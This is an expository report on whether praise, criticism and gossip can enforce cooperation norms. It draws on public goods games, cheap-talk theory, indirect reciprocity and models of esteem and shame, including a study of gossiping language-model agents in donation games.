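# Praise and Criticism as Sanctions: Whether Words Can Enforce Norms and Deter Defection

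## Verbal sanctions and the free-rider problem

A verbal sanction is praise or criticism that does not by itself change anyone's material payoff. For example, housemates complain about the one who never washes up, and a neighbour thanks the family that cleared the snow from a shared path. Such remarks interest economists, psychologists, legal scholars and philosophers because they bear on an old question: how can a group keep producing something that benefits everybody when each member does better by leaving the work to the rest? Members who take the benefit without contributing are free riding, or defecting. Computer scientists have recently begun to study the same question in groups of language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and writes messages.

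### Norms, sanctions and mere words

Criticism presupposes some standard that the target has failed to meet. Usually that standard is a norm, a shared expectation in a group about how its members ought to act. In *Norms in Law and Economics*, McAdams and Rasmusen (2005) reserve "norm" for regular behaviour that people also think right, and call a regularity without that attitude a convention. Driving on the right begins as a convention, because drivers want only to avoid collisions. It becomes a norm once people think that driving on the left is wrong as well as foolish.

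A norm can survive when hardly anyone follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid having to share their prey, because the norm of sharing still held. In *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms*, McAdams (1997) mentions that people may comply with norms out of an internalised sense of duty, fear of non-legal sanctions, or both.

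A sanction is a response to someone's conduct that is intended to reward or penalise it. McAdams and Rasmusen list negative sanctions that run from gossip, admonishment and insult through shunning and boycott to the destruction of property and violence. Some sanctions, such as fines, bonuses, refused help and exclusion, are material, meaning that they change payoffs directly. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) observe in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* that the research literature often defines a sanction more narrowly, as something that reduces another person's outcomes. This report defines sanctions by intention because, on the narrower definition, a rebuke that left its target no worse off would not count as one, and the question whether words can enforce norms would be settled before anyone had looked at the evidence.

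Criticism, threats and promises can be hard to tell apart in everyday speech. Suppose Anna shares a house with three other people and has paid nothing this month into the fund for their heating oil. If Ben tells her, "That was selfish," he criticises her, but neither of them gains or loses money. If he says, "Pay next month or I stop paying too," he makes a threat, which is a statement of what the speaker will do if the other person does not comply. If Anna says, "I'll pay my share next month," she makes a promise, which also concerns the speaker's own future conduct but judges nobody. Formal models of talk and cooperation often include announcements of this sort. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), for instance, players either announce that they intend to cooperate or stay silent before playing a donation game, in which a donor can give up something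 to provide a larger benefit to a recipient. Players make these announcements before they act, whereas Ben criticises Anna after she has failed to pay.

"Anna paid in nothing" is a plain report of fact. A rebuke adds tone, the evaluative manner of a message as distinct from the facts it reports. The two are separate in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which concerns language-model agents that gossip about one another, because an agent there selects a tone as well as writing a message. In one example, the donor Max has given Luke nothing and the agent selects "criticism"; in another, John has given Kate one unit and the agent selects "praising". A reader would learn just as much about what Max did from the record of the donation if no one had selected a tone. Among people, fact and tone are rarely so separate. In a house where everyone knows the rule, someone who reads Anna's payments aloud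 at dinner is criticising her, even in a flat voice.

Gossip can use the same words as a rebuke, but the speaker addresses them to a third party. If Ben tells Carla that Anna is selfish, Anna may never hear of it, and it affects her mainly through her reputation. Exclusion needs no words. If Ben stops inviting Anna to share meals, she loses something other than his good opinion. One reason Eriksson and colleagues give for distinguishing gossip from ostracism is that ostracism may harm a person's opportunities directly, while gossip harms them indirectly. Their survey of 22,863 people in 57 countries also suggests that people do not regard sanctions as interchangeable. In countries where respondents rated physical confrontation and ostracism as less appropriate, they rated gossip as more appropriate.

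*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) documented 1,507 responses to norm violations among 257 people. Confrontation was more likely when the offender had wronged the respondent personally, and when the respondent had more power or valued the offender more. Respondents who had less power or felt disgust were more inclined to gossip. Any difference between the outcomes of rebukes and gossip in everyday life would therefore partly reflect differences in the offences and relationships involved. This is one reason much of the research on verbal sanctions has moved into the laboratory.

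Ben's rebuke is what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send, binds no one and leaves payoffs unchanged. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) defines it almost identically, as a costless and non-binding signal. Ben's promise is also cheap talk, and so is his threat until he carries it out. "Payoff" here means money, goods or the units of a game. Whether the word "selfish" hurts Anna is a separate question, and much of the dispute about verbal sanctions depends on the answer.

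### The public goods game

Researchers usually study free riding with the public goods game, in which each contribution benefits the group but costs the contributor more than it returns to him. One set of numbers, which comes from an experiment by Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, is enough to show how it works. Four players hold 20 units each. All four decide at the same moment how many units to put into a group account and how many to keep, and every unit in the account pays 0.4 units to each of the four, whoever put it there. A player therefore earns

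20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

A player who contributes one unit gets 0.4 back, for a net loss of 0.6. The other three gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 together, so the group is 0.6 better off. If everyone contributes everything, the account holds 80 units and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32, compared with 20 if no one contributes.

The loss of 0.6 does not depend on what the others do. If three players contribute everything and the fourth keeps everything, the fourth earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 units and the contributors earn 24 each. A lone contributor among three defectors earns 8 units, while the defectors earn 28 each. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning that it earns a player the most whatever the others do. In theory, repeating the game does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to contribute in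 the last round. Since nothing a player does in the round before can change that, nobody has a reason to contribute then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

*Statistical physics of human cooperation*, a review by Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), reports that players in a single-round public goods game contribute about half of what they hold on average, with many giving everything and many giving nothing. Over repeated rounds, contributions fall, and they fell in almost every society where researchers compared the game. Perc and colleagues attribute this decline to the position of conditional cooperators, people who are glad to contribute if others do. Conditional cooperators cannot cooperate with the contributors in their group while withholding cooperation from the defectors, because the shared account pays everyone alike. The rules let them protest only by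 stopping their contributions, which also hurts the other contributors.

### Who pays for punishment

An obvious remedy is to let players punish the defector specifically. In the most common experimental version, each player sees what the others contributed and can then pay to reduce any other player's earnings by a larger amount. The defector above earned 44 units instead of the 32 he would have earned by contributing, so a loss of more than 12 would have left him worse off than if he had contributed. If, for illustration, each unit a punisher spends removes three from the target's earnings, then spending five units removes 15 and leaves the defector with 29.

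The punisher has dropped from 24 to 19, while the two contributors who did not punish keep their 24. If the fine works, the defector contributes everything in the next round, and each of the other three earns 32, which is 8 more than before. After the cost of the fine, the punisher is only 3 ahead, while the other two are 8 ahead. All three contributors gain from the punishment, but each would prefer that someone else administer it. The problem is worse when punishing is more expensive. If a punisher had to spend one unit for every unit the defector lost, a sufficient fine would cost 13, and one round of reformed behaviour would repay the punisher only 8 of it, although the three contributors together would gain 24.

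The second-order free-rider problem is that everyone gains from enforcement, but each person would rather leave the burden of it to others. Perc and colleagues report that researchers widely regard people who leave punishing to others as among the biggest obstacles to a stable system of rewards and punishments. The problem is especially severe for social norms. Elster (1989), in *Social Norms and Economic Theory*, points out that legal norms have specialist enforcers who would lose their jobs if they did not enforce them, whereas the enforcers of social norms are ordinary members of the community. *The hidden economy of esteem* gives the example of littered streets. If free riding explains why people do not keep the streets clean, though all of them would prefer clean streets, it equally explains why there is no effective norm against littering. Appealing to a norm therefore does not remove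 the free riding, because people can also leave it to others to criticize litterers.

Masclet and colleagues explain why, in theory, no one contributes if players care only about their own earnings and know when the game ends. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so no one will punish, and because everyone knows this, the threat of punishment has no effect. In experiments, however, people do punish. Perc and colleagues note that a substantial share of subjects pay to punish others, mostly low contributors, and that contributions rise as early as the first round, before anyone has been fined. They add that in some societies people also punish those who cooperate, which can undo the effect. The second-order free-rider problem therefore does not make enforcement impossible, but it leaves open why anyone pays to punish, and it gives a reason to look for enforcement that costs less.

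### Why words look like a solution, and why they should not work

Verbal criticism costs the punisher very little. If Ben's "That was selfish" could change the defector's behavior as well as a fine of fifteen units, the punisher would keep his five units, the fifteen would not be lost, and the group would deter defection without reducing its earnings. McAdams bases a theory of the origin of norms on a similar idea. People want the esteem of others, so under certain conditions someone can penalize them by withholding it, without losing anything himself. This may not even require speech. As McAdams and Rasmusen put it, praise and censure merely express esteem and disapproval, and a person can be hurt by what he believes others think of him even if nobody has said anything.

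Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) note in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* that someone who confronts a violator risks disapproval, dislike or avoidance in return. They asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to a series of norm violations. Before any manipulation, respondents chose to do nothing about 73 per cent of the time and to make a derogatory remark about 10 per cent of the time. These were imagined reactions from an overwhelmingly female sample, and some of the silence may reflect indifference to the offence. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that criticism carries no penalty for the critic and that people therefore offer it whenever a norm needs it. Even a small penalty leaves a small second-order free-rider problem, because a player who cares only about payoffs and expects no return from speaking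 will stay silent if speaking would lower his payoff by as little as a hundredth of a unit.

Even if criticism costs the critic nothing, a worse problem remains. Earnings depend only on contributions, so a rebuke does not change them. A defector who earned 44 units still has 44 after three people have called him selfish, and in the next round he will again lose 0.6 for each unit he contributes. A player who cares only about payoffs should therefore ignore what the others say. Masclet and colleagues draw the same conclusion for a game in which players can send each other points of disapproval that do not affect anyone's earnings. In equilibrium no one contributes, and any pattern of points is compatible with that outcome, so the theory does not predict who will criticise whom.

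The puzzle arises in this strict form only in games that are played once or have a known end. If another round is always possible, a player can earn more by contributing when others would respond to defection by no longer contributing. Talk about past conduct might then matter to someone who cares only about earnings.

There are three main answers. The first is that criticism deters because it is a sign that the critic, or others who hear it, may withhold cooperation, refuse help or impose a fine. The second is that disapproval is unpleasant in itself, so its target bears a disapproval cost apart from any material consequence. The third is that the target and any bystanders learn from criticism what the group expects of its members, and those who are willing to do their part adjust. All three can be true of a single remark. When Ben calls Anna selfish, she may reasonably fear for next month's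 oil, feel ashamed, and learn that the others had never thought of the fund as optional.

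## The view that words deter only through what follows them

Borrowers try to avoid a bad credit report, even though the report itself takes no money from them, because lenders read it. Perhaps criticism deters in the same way. Anna may not care that Ben thinks she is selfish. But if Carla hears about it and stops lending Anna her car, Anna has a reason to pay into the oil fund, even if she cares only about money and goods.

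This view is attractive because it assumes only that agents are self-interested and can to some extent foresee what others will do. They need not want to be liked or care about norms. The view therefore covers any agent that pursues its own payoff, whether or not words can hurt it. For criticism to deter in this way, though, the people who hear it must have reason to believe it and must benefit from acting on it.

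### When cheap talk carries information

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain that a message affects payoffs only through the listener's response, which the speaker may care about a good deal. They regard it as a confusion to argue that nobody should believe a message because it has no direct effect on payoffs.

In their example, a firm wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. It would like to give her the demanding job if her ability is high and the undemanding one if it is low, but only she knows her ability. If Sally would be bored in a job too easy for her and overwhelmed in one too hard, she wants the firm to know the truth, so she answers truthfully and the firm believes her. If instead the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability in either case, so the firm learns nothing from the claim and ignores it.

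Ben's complaint to Carla could be of either kind. If they both only want to avoid wasting favours on free riders, Ben has no reason to mislead her. If he wants Carla's car for himself at weekends, he will call Anna selfish however much she has paid.

Most complaints probably fall in between, because an injured party tends to want the offender to suffer a little more than the hearer thinks right. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) found that in such partial conflicts the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that talk can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) sets out a version with simple arithmetic, in which each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from the outcome that party wants. Suppose Anna's shortfall is equally likely to be any value from 0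 to 1. Carla wants to cut her favours to Anna by exactly the size of the shortfall, and Ben wants her to cut them by 0.1 more.

Carla cannot rely on Ben to report exact figures. If she took his number at face value he would add 0.1, and if she subtracted 0.1 he would add 0.2. But she can rely on two vague phrases. Ben says "a bit short" when the shortfall is below 0.3 and "she has hardly paid" when it is above, and Carla cuts by the average for that range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a shortfall of exactly 0.3 Ben would like a cut of 0.4, which is halfway between the two. Below 0.3 the milder phrase brings a cut closer to the one he wants, and above 0.3 the harsher phrase does, so he has no reason to misuse either. If he wanted an extra cut of 0.25 or more, Carla could not rely on even these two phrases.

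Even in these cases, where talk *can* inform, there is always another equilibrium in which it does not, called a babbling equilibrium. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines it as one in which the sender's message does not depend on what he knows and the receiver's action does not depend on the message. If Carla ignores whatever Ben says, he has no reason to base his words on what he knows, and she is right to ignore words that aren't based on it, so neither can gain by changing alone.

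Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Communication can still fail because the listener doesn't believe the speaker, but it shouldn't fail because the listener doesn't understand. This seems right about conversation but is less reassuring about cooperation, because Carla may understand and believe what Ben says about Anna and still have no reason to act on it.

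Talk about the future gives people who care only about their own payoffs no reason to cooperate in a game they play once. Farrell and Rabin consider two partners who each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both choose high and 6 if both choose low. If they differ, the one who chooses low gets 8 and the other gets 5. A promise of high effort is not credible, because the speaker wants his partner to believe it whatever he intends to do, and he does better by choosing low even if his partner believes him. For words to matter to such players, someone must be able to act on them later.

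### Telling others whom to stop helping

The donation game provides such occasions. In the version that *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* analyses, players meet in pairs, and in each pair a donor decides whether to pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. In the next round the two swap roles and meet new partners. No pair meets twice, so a recipient cannot return a favour or take revenge. Self-interested players can therefore have a reason to give only under indirect reciprocity, in which players help those known to have helped others.

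Suppose everyone follows a simple rule: give to a recipient with a clean record, and refuse one who has ever refused. A donor with a clean record who gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. Players usually care less about later rounds, so let each round count for γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is between 0 and 1. The whole stream is then worth

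−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) + γ²(γb − c) + … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

If the donor refuses, he saves c, but nobody gives to him again, and he has no reason to give to anybody else. His payoff is 0 from then on. Since 1 − γ² is positive, giving is at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c, or

γ ≥ c/b.

Each gift costs c today and secures a gift of b tomorrow, which is worth γb today. With c = 1 and b = 5, the threshold for γ is 0.2. A player with γ = 0.5 values the stream at (2.5 − 1)/0.75 = 2 and should give, while a player with γ = 0.1 values it at about −0.5 and should refuse. A low γ can reflect either impatience or the chance that there will be no next round. For an otherwise perfectly patient player, γ = 0.2 means the game has an 80 per cent chance of stopping after each round.

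### What a message can change

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* contains four results about this game, which differ in how long it lasts and who learns what the donor did.

If everyone knows which round is the last, self-interested players never cooperate, even when the whole community sees every act. The reasoning is the same as for a public goods game with a known last round.

If the game has no end but only the donor and recipient see what the donor did, donors again refuse in every round. The recipient knows about the refusal but will never meet the donor again, and nobody else saw it. The proof depends on everyone outside the pair responding only to public information. A recipient whose donor refused him could in principle refuse his own next partner, who could do the same to someone else, until someone refused the original defector. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, describe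 this mechanism, which is called contagion and is due to the economist Michihiro Kandori. Contagion needs no words, but it does need a community small enough for the refusals to reach the defector. It also punishes the innocent along with the guilty, much as a conditional cooperator does when he stops paying into a shared account.

If everyone sees every act and the game never ends, cooperation is possible when γ is at least c/b. Donors then keep giving because a single refusal could end all giving.

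In the fourth result, which is the important one for verbal sanctions, only the pair see the act, but the recipient then broadcasts a message about it to the community. According to the paper, cooperation is again possible when γ is at least c/b. The message lets the players do as well as if they had all seen the act, whereas without it the only equilibrium is universal refusal. This clearly shows that cheap talk could deter defection among people who care only about payoffs.

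Universal refusal is still an equilibrium in both of the games in which cooperation is possible. If no other donor gives to anyone, whatever the reports, a donor who gives loses c and gets nothing back, however warmly the recipient praises him. Giving also goes unrewarded if recipients send false reports and donors therefore disregard them. Shared language may rule out the second possibility, but not the first, in which everyone understands the reports and nobody expects anyone to act on them. Words could therefore sustain cooperation among selfish players when γ ≥ c/b, but whether they will depends on what the players expect of one another.

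### Why tell the truth about a defector?

Suppose Max refuses to give to Luke. Luke gains nothing by reporting it, because he will never meet Max again and other donors will treat Luke according to his own record, whatever he has said about Max. The proof shows only that Luke cannot gain by lying, and he cannot lose by it either.

Such indifference is fragile, because the small effort of writing, or a small risk that Max's friends will resent the complaint, would be enough to keep Luke quiet. Wolitzky raises a similar worry about cheap-talk models in which the sender does not care about the facts he reports. If the sender's preferences shifted very slightly, those shifts would presumably determine what he said, rather than the facts.

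Even a slight motive to speak would be enough to make Luke criticize Max. He might do it out of honesty, or simply because he is annoyed. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. This does not refute the view, which concerns why words deter the person they are about. Luke can speak out of honesty or spite while Max gives for purely material reasons. But an explanation that began with self-interest alone now depends on some other motive to get Luke to speak.

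The difficulty is worse when the victim has dealings with the people he would tell. Ali and Miller study communities in which the same partners meet repeatedly. Their simplest example has three players, here called Anna, Ben and Carla. Each pair meets at random times to work together, and only those two see how hard each of them works. An effort of a lowers the payoff of the person who makes it by a² and raises the partner's by a + a². Before they start, the two can tell each other about past dealings with the third, and they can leave things out but cannot make things up.

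If each pair relied only on the threat to stop working together, the highest effort it could sustain would be λ/r, where λ is how often pairs meet and r is the rate at which they discount the future. When λ and r are both 1, this effort is 1. If every betrayal automatically became known, anyone who cheated one partner would lose both partners, and each pair could sustain an effort of 2.

Now suppose people can choose what to report. All three have been working at an effort of 1.25 when Anna cheats Ben. If Ben tells Carla, they both shun Anna for good. Ben and Carla then have only each other to lose, so their effort falls to 1, and the relationship is worth 2 to Ben from then on. If he says nothing, Carla still puts in 1.25, and he can slack while she works and collect 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.8, immediately. Ben therefore does better by keeping quiet about Anna and cheating Carla. He faces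 the same temptation at any common effort above 1, so permanent ostracism achieves nothing the pairs could not have achieved separately.

Announcing betrayals to the whole community helps, but the benefit is fragile. Ben loses nothing by reporting Anna if she is certain to confess, and Anna loses nothing by confessing if Ben is certain to report her. Ali and Miller point out that even a slight disadvantage to revealing the evidence would lead both to conceal it.

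Their remedy is forgiveness. If Anna will eventually be forgiven, Ben can expect to work with her again, and he would put that future work at risk by cheating Carla. They prove that temporary ostracism can do strictly better than permanent ostracism when people are patient enough or the community is large enough. They cite field studies of medieval traders and of neighbours who share land, which describe communities that spread complaints by word of mouth and also forgive. That fits the theory, though people may forgive for other reasons. A complaint can therefore deter more when its consequences are milder, because victims are then more willing to make it.

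### Refusing a defector

The proof of the fourth result also has a gap. It considers the donor's own record but not what happens when a donor with a clean record meets a known defector. The message in the proof is only a label, "cooperate" or "defect". Suppose that Luke has reported Max, and that John, whose record is clean, is now the donor with Max as his recipient. The rule requires John to refuse. Max then truthfully reports that John defected, and nobody gives to John after that. With c = 1, b = 5 and γ = 0.5, John would do better to give to Max, since this preserves a stream of payoffs worth 2, while refusing leaves him with 0. But if John and others in his position give to Max, Max has no punishment to fear.

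One could try to repair the argument by adopting the harsher rule from the game in which everyone sees everything, under which a single reported refusal ends all giving. John would then have nothing left to protect, but Luke would now have a reason to lie, because a truthful complaint about Max would end the giving that Luke benefits from.

A better fix is to judge a refusal by whom the donor refused. In the simplest models of indirect reciprocity, developed by the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, a player's reputation depends only on his own acts. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* contrasts these with second-order norms, under which the reputation of the person he dealt with also counts. If the community excuses John for refusing a known defector, he keeps his unit and his good reputation.

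This would also largely solve the second-order free-rider problem. In the public goods game, a punisher had to spend five units to impose an adequate fine. Here John punishes Max by keeping a unit he would otherwise have given away, so he has no reason to leave the job to someone else. The only remaining burden falls on Luke, who has to send the report.

### What tone could add

The argument so far requires only that Luke report that Max gave him nothing, however he words it. A paragraph about Max's greed would also work, but only because it contains the same fact. Even the repair in John's case needs only the further fact that the person he refused had himself refused others.

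*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* nonetheless describes harsh gossip as a cost-free verbal punishment, on the ground that negative tones signal disapproval and future ostracism. It is hard to see how this could work in the paper's game if players care only about payoffs. Luke will never meet Max again, so his anger doesn't predict how he will treat Max. The other donors already refuse Max completely because of his label, so a harsh tone cannot make them refuse him more.

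Tone could carry information in a richer setting. Where offences vary in seriousness, mockery might indicate a small one and harsh criticism a grave one, just as "a bit short" and "she has hardly paid" distinguished different sizes of shortfall in Anna's case. Where a community could settle on either refusing defectors or ignoring the reports, tone might also help it settle on refusal, but it would do so by conveying what the group expects. In either case, a plain sentence with the same content should work as well. Experiments, including the paper's own, are needed to test whether this holds for language-model agents.

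### Where words should have no effect

If words deter only through what follows them, criticism should have no effect when nothing can follow it. It should not raise contributions among strangers who play once and anonymously, in a last round that everyone knows is the last, or when only the target hears it and he will never meet the critic again. A private rebuke between people who will meet again could still deter, since it may warn the target that the critic is about to stop cooperating.

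On this view, criticism should also deter less as c/b rises. If the cost of giving, c, rises from 1 to 3 while b stays at 5, the threshold for γ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Criticism should also deter less when hearers cannot tell who defected or have no help to withhold from the defector. A neutral report should deter as much as an angry one that conveys the same facts.

If words deter only through what follows them, then strictly speaking criticism should have no effect in any round of a game with a known end. But real groups contain conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do. A selfish player who knows this may contribute early on to keep them contributing, and may heed criticism as a sign that they are about to stop. He no longer has that reason in the last round, which makes it a better test of the view than earlier rounds. The success of criticism in long-running public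 games does little to favour the view over its rivals, since people who were merely ashamed would behave in much the same way. Stronger evidence against the view would be people contributing more in a single anonymous round because strangers can criticise them afterwards, since they cannot be doing it to secure the strangers' future help.

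## The view that disapproval is itself a cost

A person who contributes more in a single anonymous round because strangers can criticise him afterwards presumably cares what they think of him. Suppose Anna is moving abroad and will never see her housemates again. She might still pay for her last month's oil because she would hate them to remember her as a sponger. Economists usually describe people as wanting money and goods, but rational choice theory allows them to want other things too. If being thought badly of lowers Anna's welfare directly, she can rationally give up money to avoid it.

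### Customs, approval and peer pressure

Akerlof (1980), in *A Theory of Social Custom, of which Unemployment may be One Consequence*, found that a custom can persist even if it disadvantages the people who follow it, as long as those who break it lose reputation. His example is a "fair" wage that stays above the level at which everyone who wants work could find it. Such models have several equilibria, so the same population might keep the custom or abandon it. Akerlof's sanction jumps as the violation gets larger, but Romer (1984), in *The Theory of Social Custom*, showed that disadvantageous customs can also survive when the sanction grows continuously.

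Hollander (1990), in *A Social Exchange Approach to Voluntary Cooperation*, assumed that people cooperate to win social approval, which he treated as an emotional activity. In his model, as López-Pérez and Vorsatz (2009) summarise it in *On Approval and Disapproval*, identical people decide how much to give to a collective good. Each receives more approval the more he gives, plus an extra amount if he gives more than the average. Hollander concluded that voluntary cooperation falls when a market for the good opens or the government intervenes, so the effects of approval and material incentives do not simply add up.

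In 1992 the economists Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear applied a similar idea to firms. If ten workers share their output equally, one who produces an extra £100 by working late gets £10 of it but bears all the tiredness. Kandel and Lazear therefore subtract a further cost from his utility, which they call peer pressure. As López-Pérez and Vorsatz describe it, this cost can fall as he works harder, and it can be greater if he works less than average or if his colleagues monitor him.

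### Guilt and shame

Peer pressure in this sense covers two emotions. Masclet and colleagues describe guilt as the discomfort people feel when they have harmed others, and shame as the discomfort they feel when others identify them as the offender. *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame* (2025) likewise ties psychological guilt to a person's own belief that he has done wrong. If Anna secretly underpays, she may feel guilty although nobody suspects her. She may also feel ashamed without having done anything wrong, if the bank loses her payment and her housemates think she never made it.

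Some game theorists define guilt differently, as a cost of doing what the other person did not expect. López-Pérez and Vorsatz point out that this also differs from a cost of disapproval. Anna's housemates may fully expect her not to pay and still think badly of her for it.

Guilt needs no observer, so it should restrain Anna about equally whether or not anyone can criticise her. It cannot explain why people would behave better when criticism becomes possible, unless the prospect of criticism makes them think about the harm they do. Shame can explain this more directly. Writers have long disagreed about how much people care about an audience, as opposed to their own good opinion of themselves. Adam Smith held that the desire to deserve esteem takes priority over the desire to receive it. Brennan replies in *Self-esteem and social esteem* that, if so, the size of the audience, and especially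 total secrecy, would have only minor effects on conduct, and that the evidence suggests otherwise.

### How much disapproval is enough

The simplest model subtracts disapproval from earnings. Let a player's utility be

money − δ × (disapproval points received),

where δ is the amount of money, in units of the game, that he would give up to avoid one point. In the public goods game of Masclet and colleagues, where a player gains 0.6 for each unit he withholds, each player can give any other up to ten points of disapproval. Suppose that each of the three others gives him half a point for every unit he withholds. A withheld unit then brings 1.5 points, which cost him 1.5δ, so contributing it pays when

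1.5δ > 0.6, or δ > 0.4.

The same threshold holds for larger amounts, because the gain and the disapproval grow in proportion. A player who withholds all 20 units gains 12 and receives 30 points, the most the rules allow. If δ is 0.4, those points are as bad for him as losing 12 units, which exactly offsets his gain. If δ is 0.5, they are as bad as losing 15, and he does better to contribute everything. If δ is 0.3, they are only as bad as losing 9, so he keeps his 20 units and accepts the disapproval.

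In that last case, the criticism doesn't deter him, but it leaves him worse off by the equivalent of 9 units and benefits nobody else. If disapproval is a real cost, criticism that fails to deter is wasteful, like an ineffective fine, although the loss doesn't appear in anyone's earnings.

The half-point rule measures everyone against a player who gives everything, but people more often judge one another by what is usual. *The hidden economy of esteem*, by the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit, gives the example of a dog owner who leaves his dog's mess on the pavement. He attracts more disesteem, or low opinion, where most owners clean up than where few do.

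Suppose that each of the others gives a player half a disapproval point for every unit by which he falls short of the average of the other three. Let δ be above 0.4 for everyone, and let all four contribute 7 units. A player who drops to 6 saves 0.6 but loses more than that through disapproval, and if he rises to 8, he loses 0.6 and gains nothing. Nobody has a reason to change his contribution, and the same is true if all four contribute 0, 20, or any amount in between. Everyone in one group could therefore contribute while nobody did in another group of equally sensitive people, and disapproval would keep both groups where they were.

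Approval could move the players away from contributing nothing. If the others admired a player for each unit above the average as much as they disapproved of each unit below it, an extra unit would be worth 1.5δ to him whatever the others gave. Everyone with δ above 0.4 would then contribute all 20 units, and this would be the only equilibrium. Hollander's model, which also rewards giving more than the average, has a single equilibrium too. In the four-player case, nobody would give more than the average, so nobody would be admired, but each would earn 32 units instead of 20.

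### Opinions cost nothing to form

Brennan and Pettit call the second-order free-rider problem a pseudo-problem when norms are enforced by esteem. They assume that people care what others think of them, even if the others say and do nothing. They also assume that people often know when others have seen what they did, and that their conduct affects the opinion others form. Given these assumptions, neighbours can penalise a litterer simply by seeing him drop the litter. Thinking less of him is an involuntary response to how he appears to them, so no neighbour can save himself trouble by leaving the disapproval to the others.

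This is a good answer for opinions, but somebody must still find out what Anna did. Litter is easy to see, whereas an unpaid share may come to light only if someone checks the account. The answer also doesn't extend to speech. Brennan and Pettit themselves treat expressing an opinion as a voluntary service or disservice, like choosing whether to pay attention to someone or associate with him. Spoken criticism therefore keeps its small second-order problem, though the silent opinion may already have helped enforce the norm.

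People cannot choose their opinions, which also limits how far they can use criticism as a tool. Ben cannot decide to think badly of Anna. If she notices that he scolds the whole house just before the bills arrive, she may conclude that he is trying to collect money and learn nothing about his opinion of her. Brennan and Pettit make a similar point about praise, which loses its value when the speaker obviously wants something in return.

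### Being judged and being told

If Anna already knows what her housemates think, it is less clear what their words add. López-Pérez and Vorsatz examine this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 180 if they cooperate and 100 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 260 and the other earns 80. A player therefore earns 80 more by defecting if the other cooperates, and 20 more if the other defects.

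In their model, a player gains a fixed amount of utility, s, if the other player approves of his choice and loses s if the other disapproves. If he is certain that the other would approve of cooperation and disapprove of defection, cooperating gives him 2s more utility from these judgments than defecting. He should therefore cooperate with someone certain to cooperate if s is above 40, and with someone certain to defect if s is above 10. If he expects the other to judge both choices alike, he should defect however large s is.

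Suppose the players can send each other a message of approval or disapproval after they have chosen. The message arrives too late to change what a player expected the other to think of him, so it should not affect his choice. The assumption that people mind others' opinions can thus explain why they cooperate, but not why they would cooperate more when they can criticise each other.

López-Pérez and Vorsatz suggest two additions. Expecting a message may make players think about the other person's opinion when they would otherwise have ignored it. Players may also dislike being told of the disapproval, as well as being judged, because a disapproving message makes them regret their choice. Only the second addition implies that the words themselves hurt. It also allows tone to matter, since a contemptuous message might hurt more than a mild one that reported the same facts and came from someone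 with the same opinion. A player who minded only the opinion would care about tone only as a sign of how low the opinion was.

### People who do not mind

The model allows δ to differ between players and to be zero for some, as it may be for a machine. This is a serious problem for deterrence because people who keep defecting in full view of others will tend to have a low δ, so criticism falls mostly on the people it affects least. A player with δ = 0.1 who receives all 30 points loses the equivalent of 3 units, but he has gained 12 by defecting. The other three players would need to give him 120 points to deter him.

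He may also weaken the pressure on everyone else. If he doesn't care about free riding enough to disapprove of it, each of the other players has only two critics. A withheld unit then brings one point instead of 1.5, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. With two such players, the threshold for the remaining two rises to 1.2.

Still, a group can survive a few shameless members, because three full contributors are better off alongside one defector than they would be if nobody contributed. Some defectors may also be sensitive to disapproval but not expect any. López-Pérez and Vorsatz asked 62 subjects, before they played an anonymous prisoner's dilemma, how they thought the other player would judge each choice. Of those who defected, 43 per cent expected a defecting partner to think worse of cooperation than of defection. They may have believed this because it was convenient. If they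 were sincere, though, a high δ would have given them no reason to cooperate with someone they expected to defect, and changing their conduct would require correcting their view of what others disapprove of.

Another doubt is whether disapproval hurts in itself. In most people's experience, colder treatment follows it, so what feels like shame could be fear of that treatment. Brennan and Pettit allow that disesteem may be bad for either reason. Noussair, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Emotions in Public Goods Games*, used software to read players' faces and found that receiving costless disapproval points went with more negative expressions. But their groups stayed together for ten rounds, so a player might have looked unhappy because he expected the others to stop contributing.

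People may have learned to dislike disapproval because it so often preceded bad treatment, and yet now dislike it for its own sake. A dog that has learned to fear a raised hand cowers even when nobody means to hit it. If Anna feels a pang at the thought of her housemates' contempt after she has moved abroad, that pang can deter her, whatever its origin. The origin would still affect how long the deterrent lasts, because a learned fear may wear off if bad treatment never follows.

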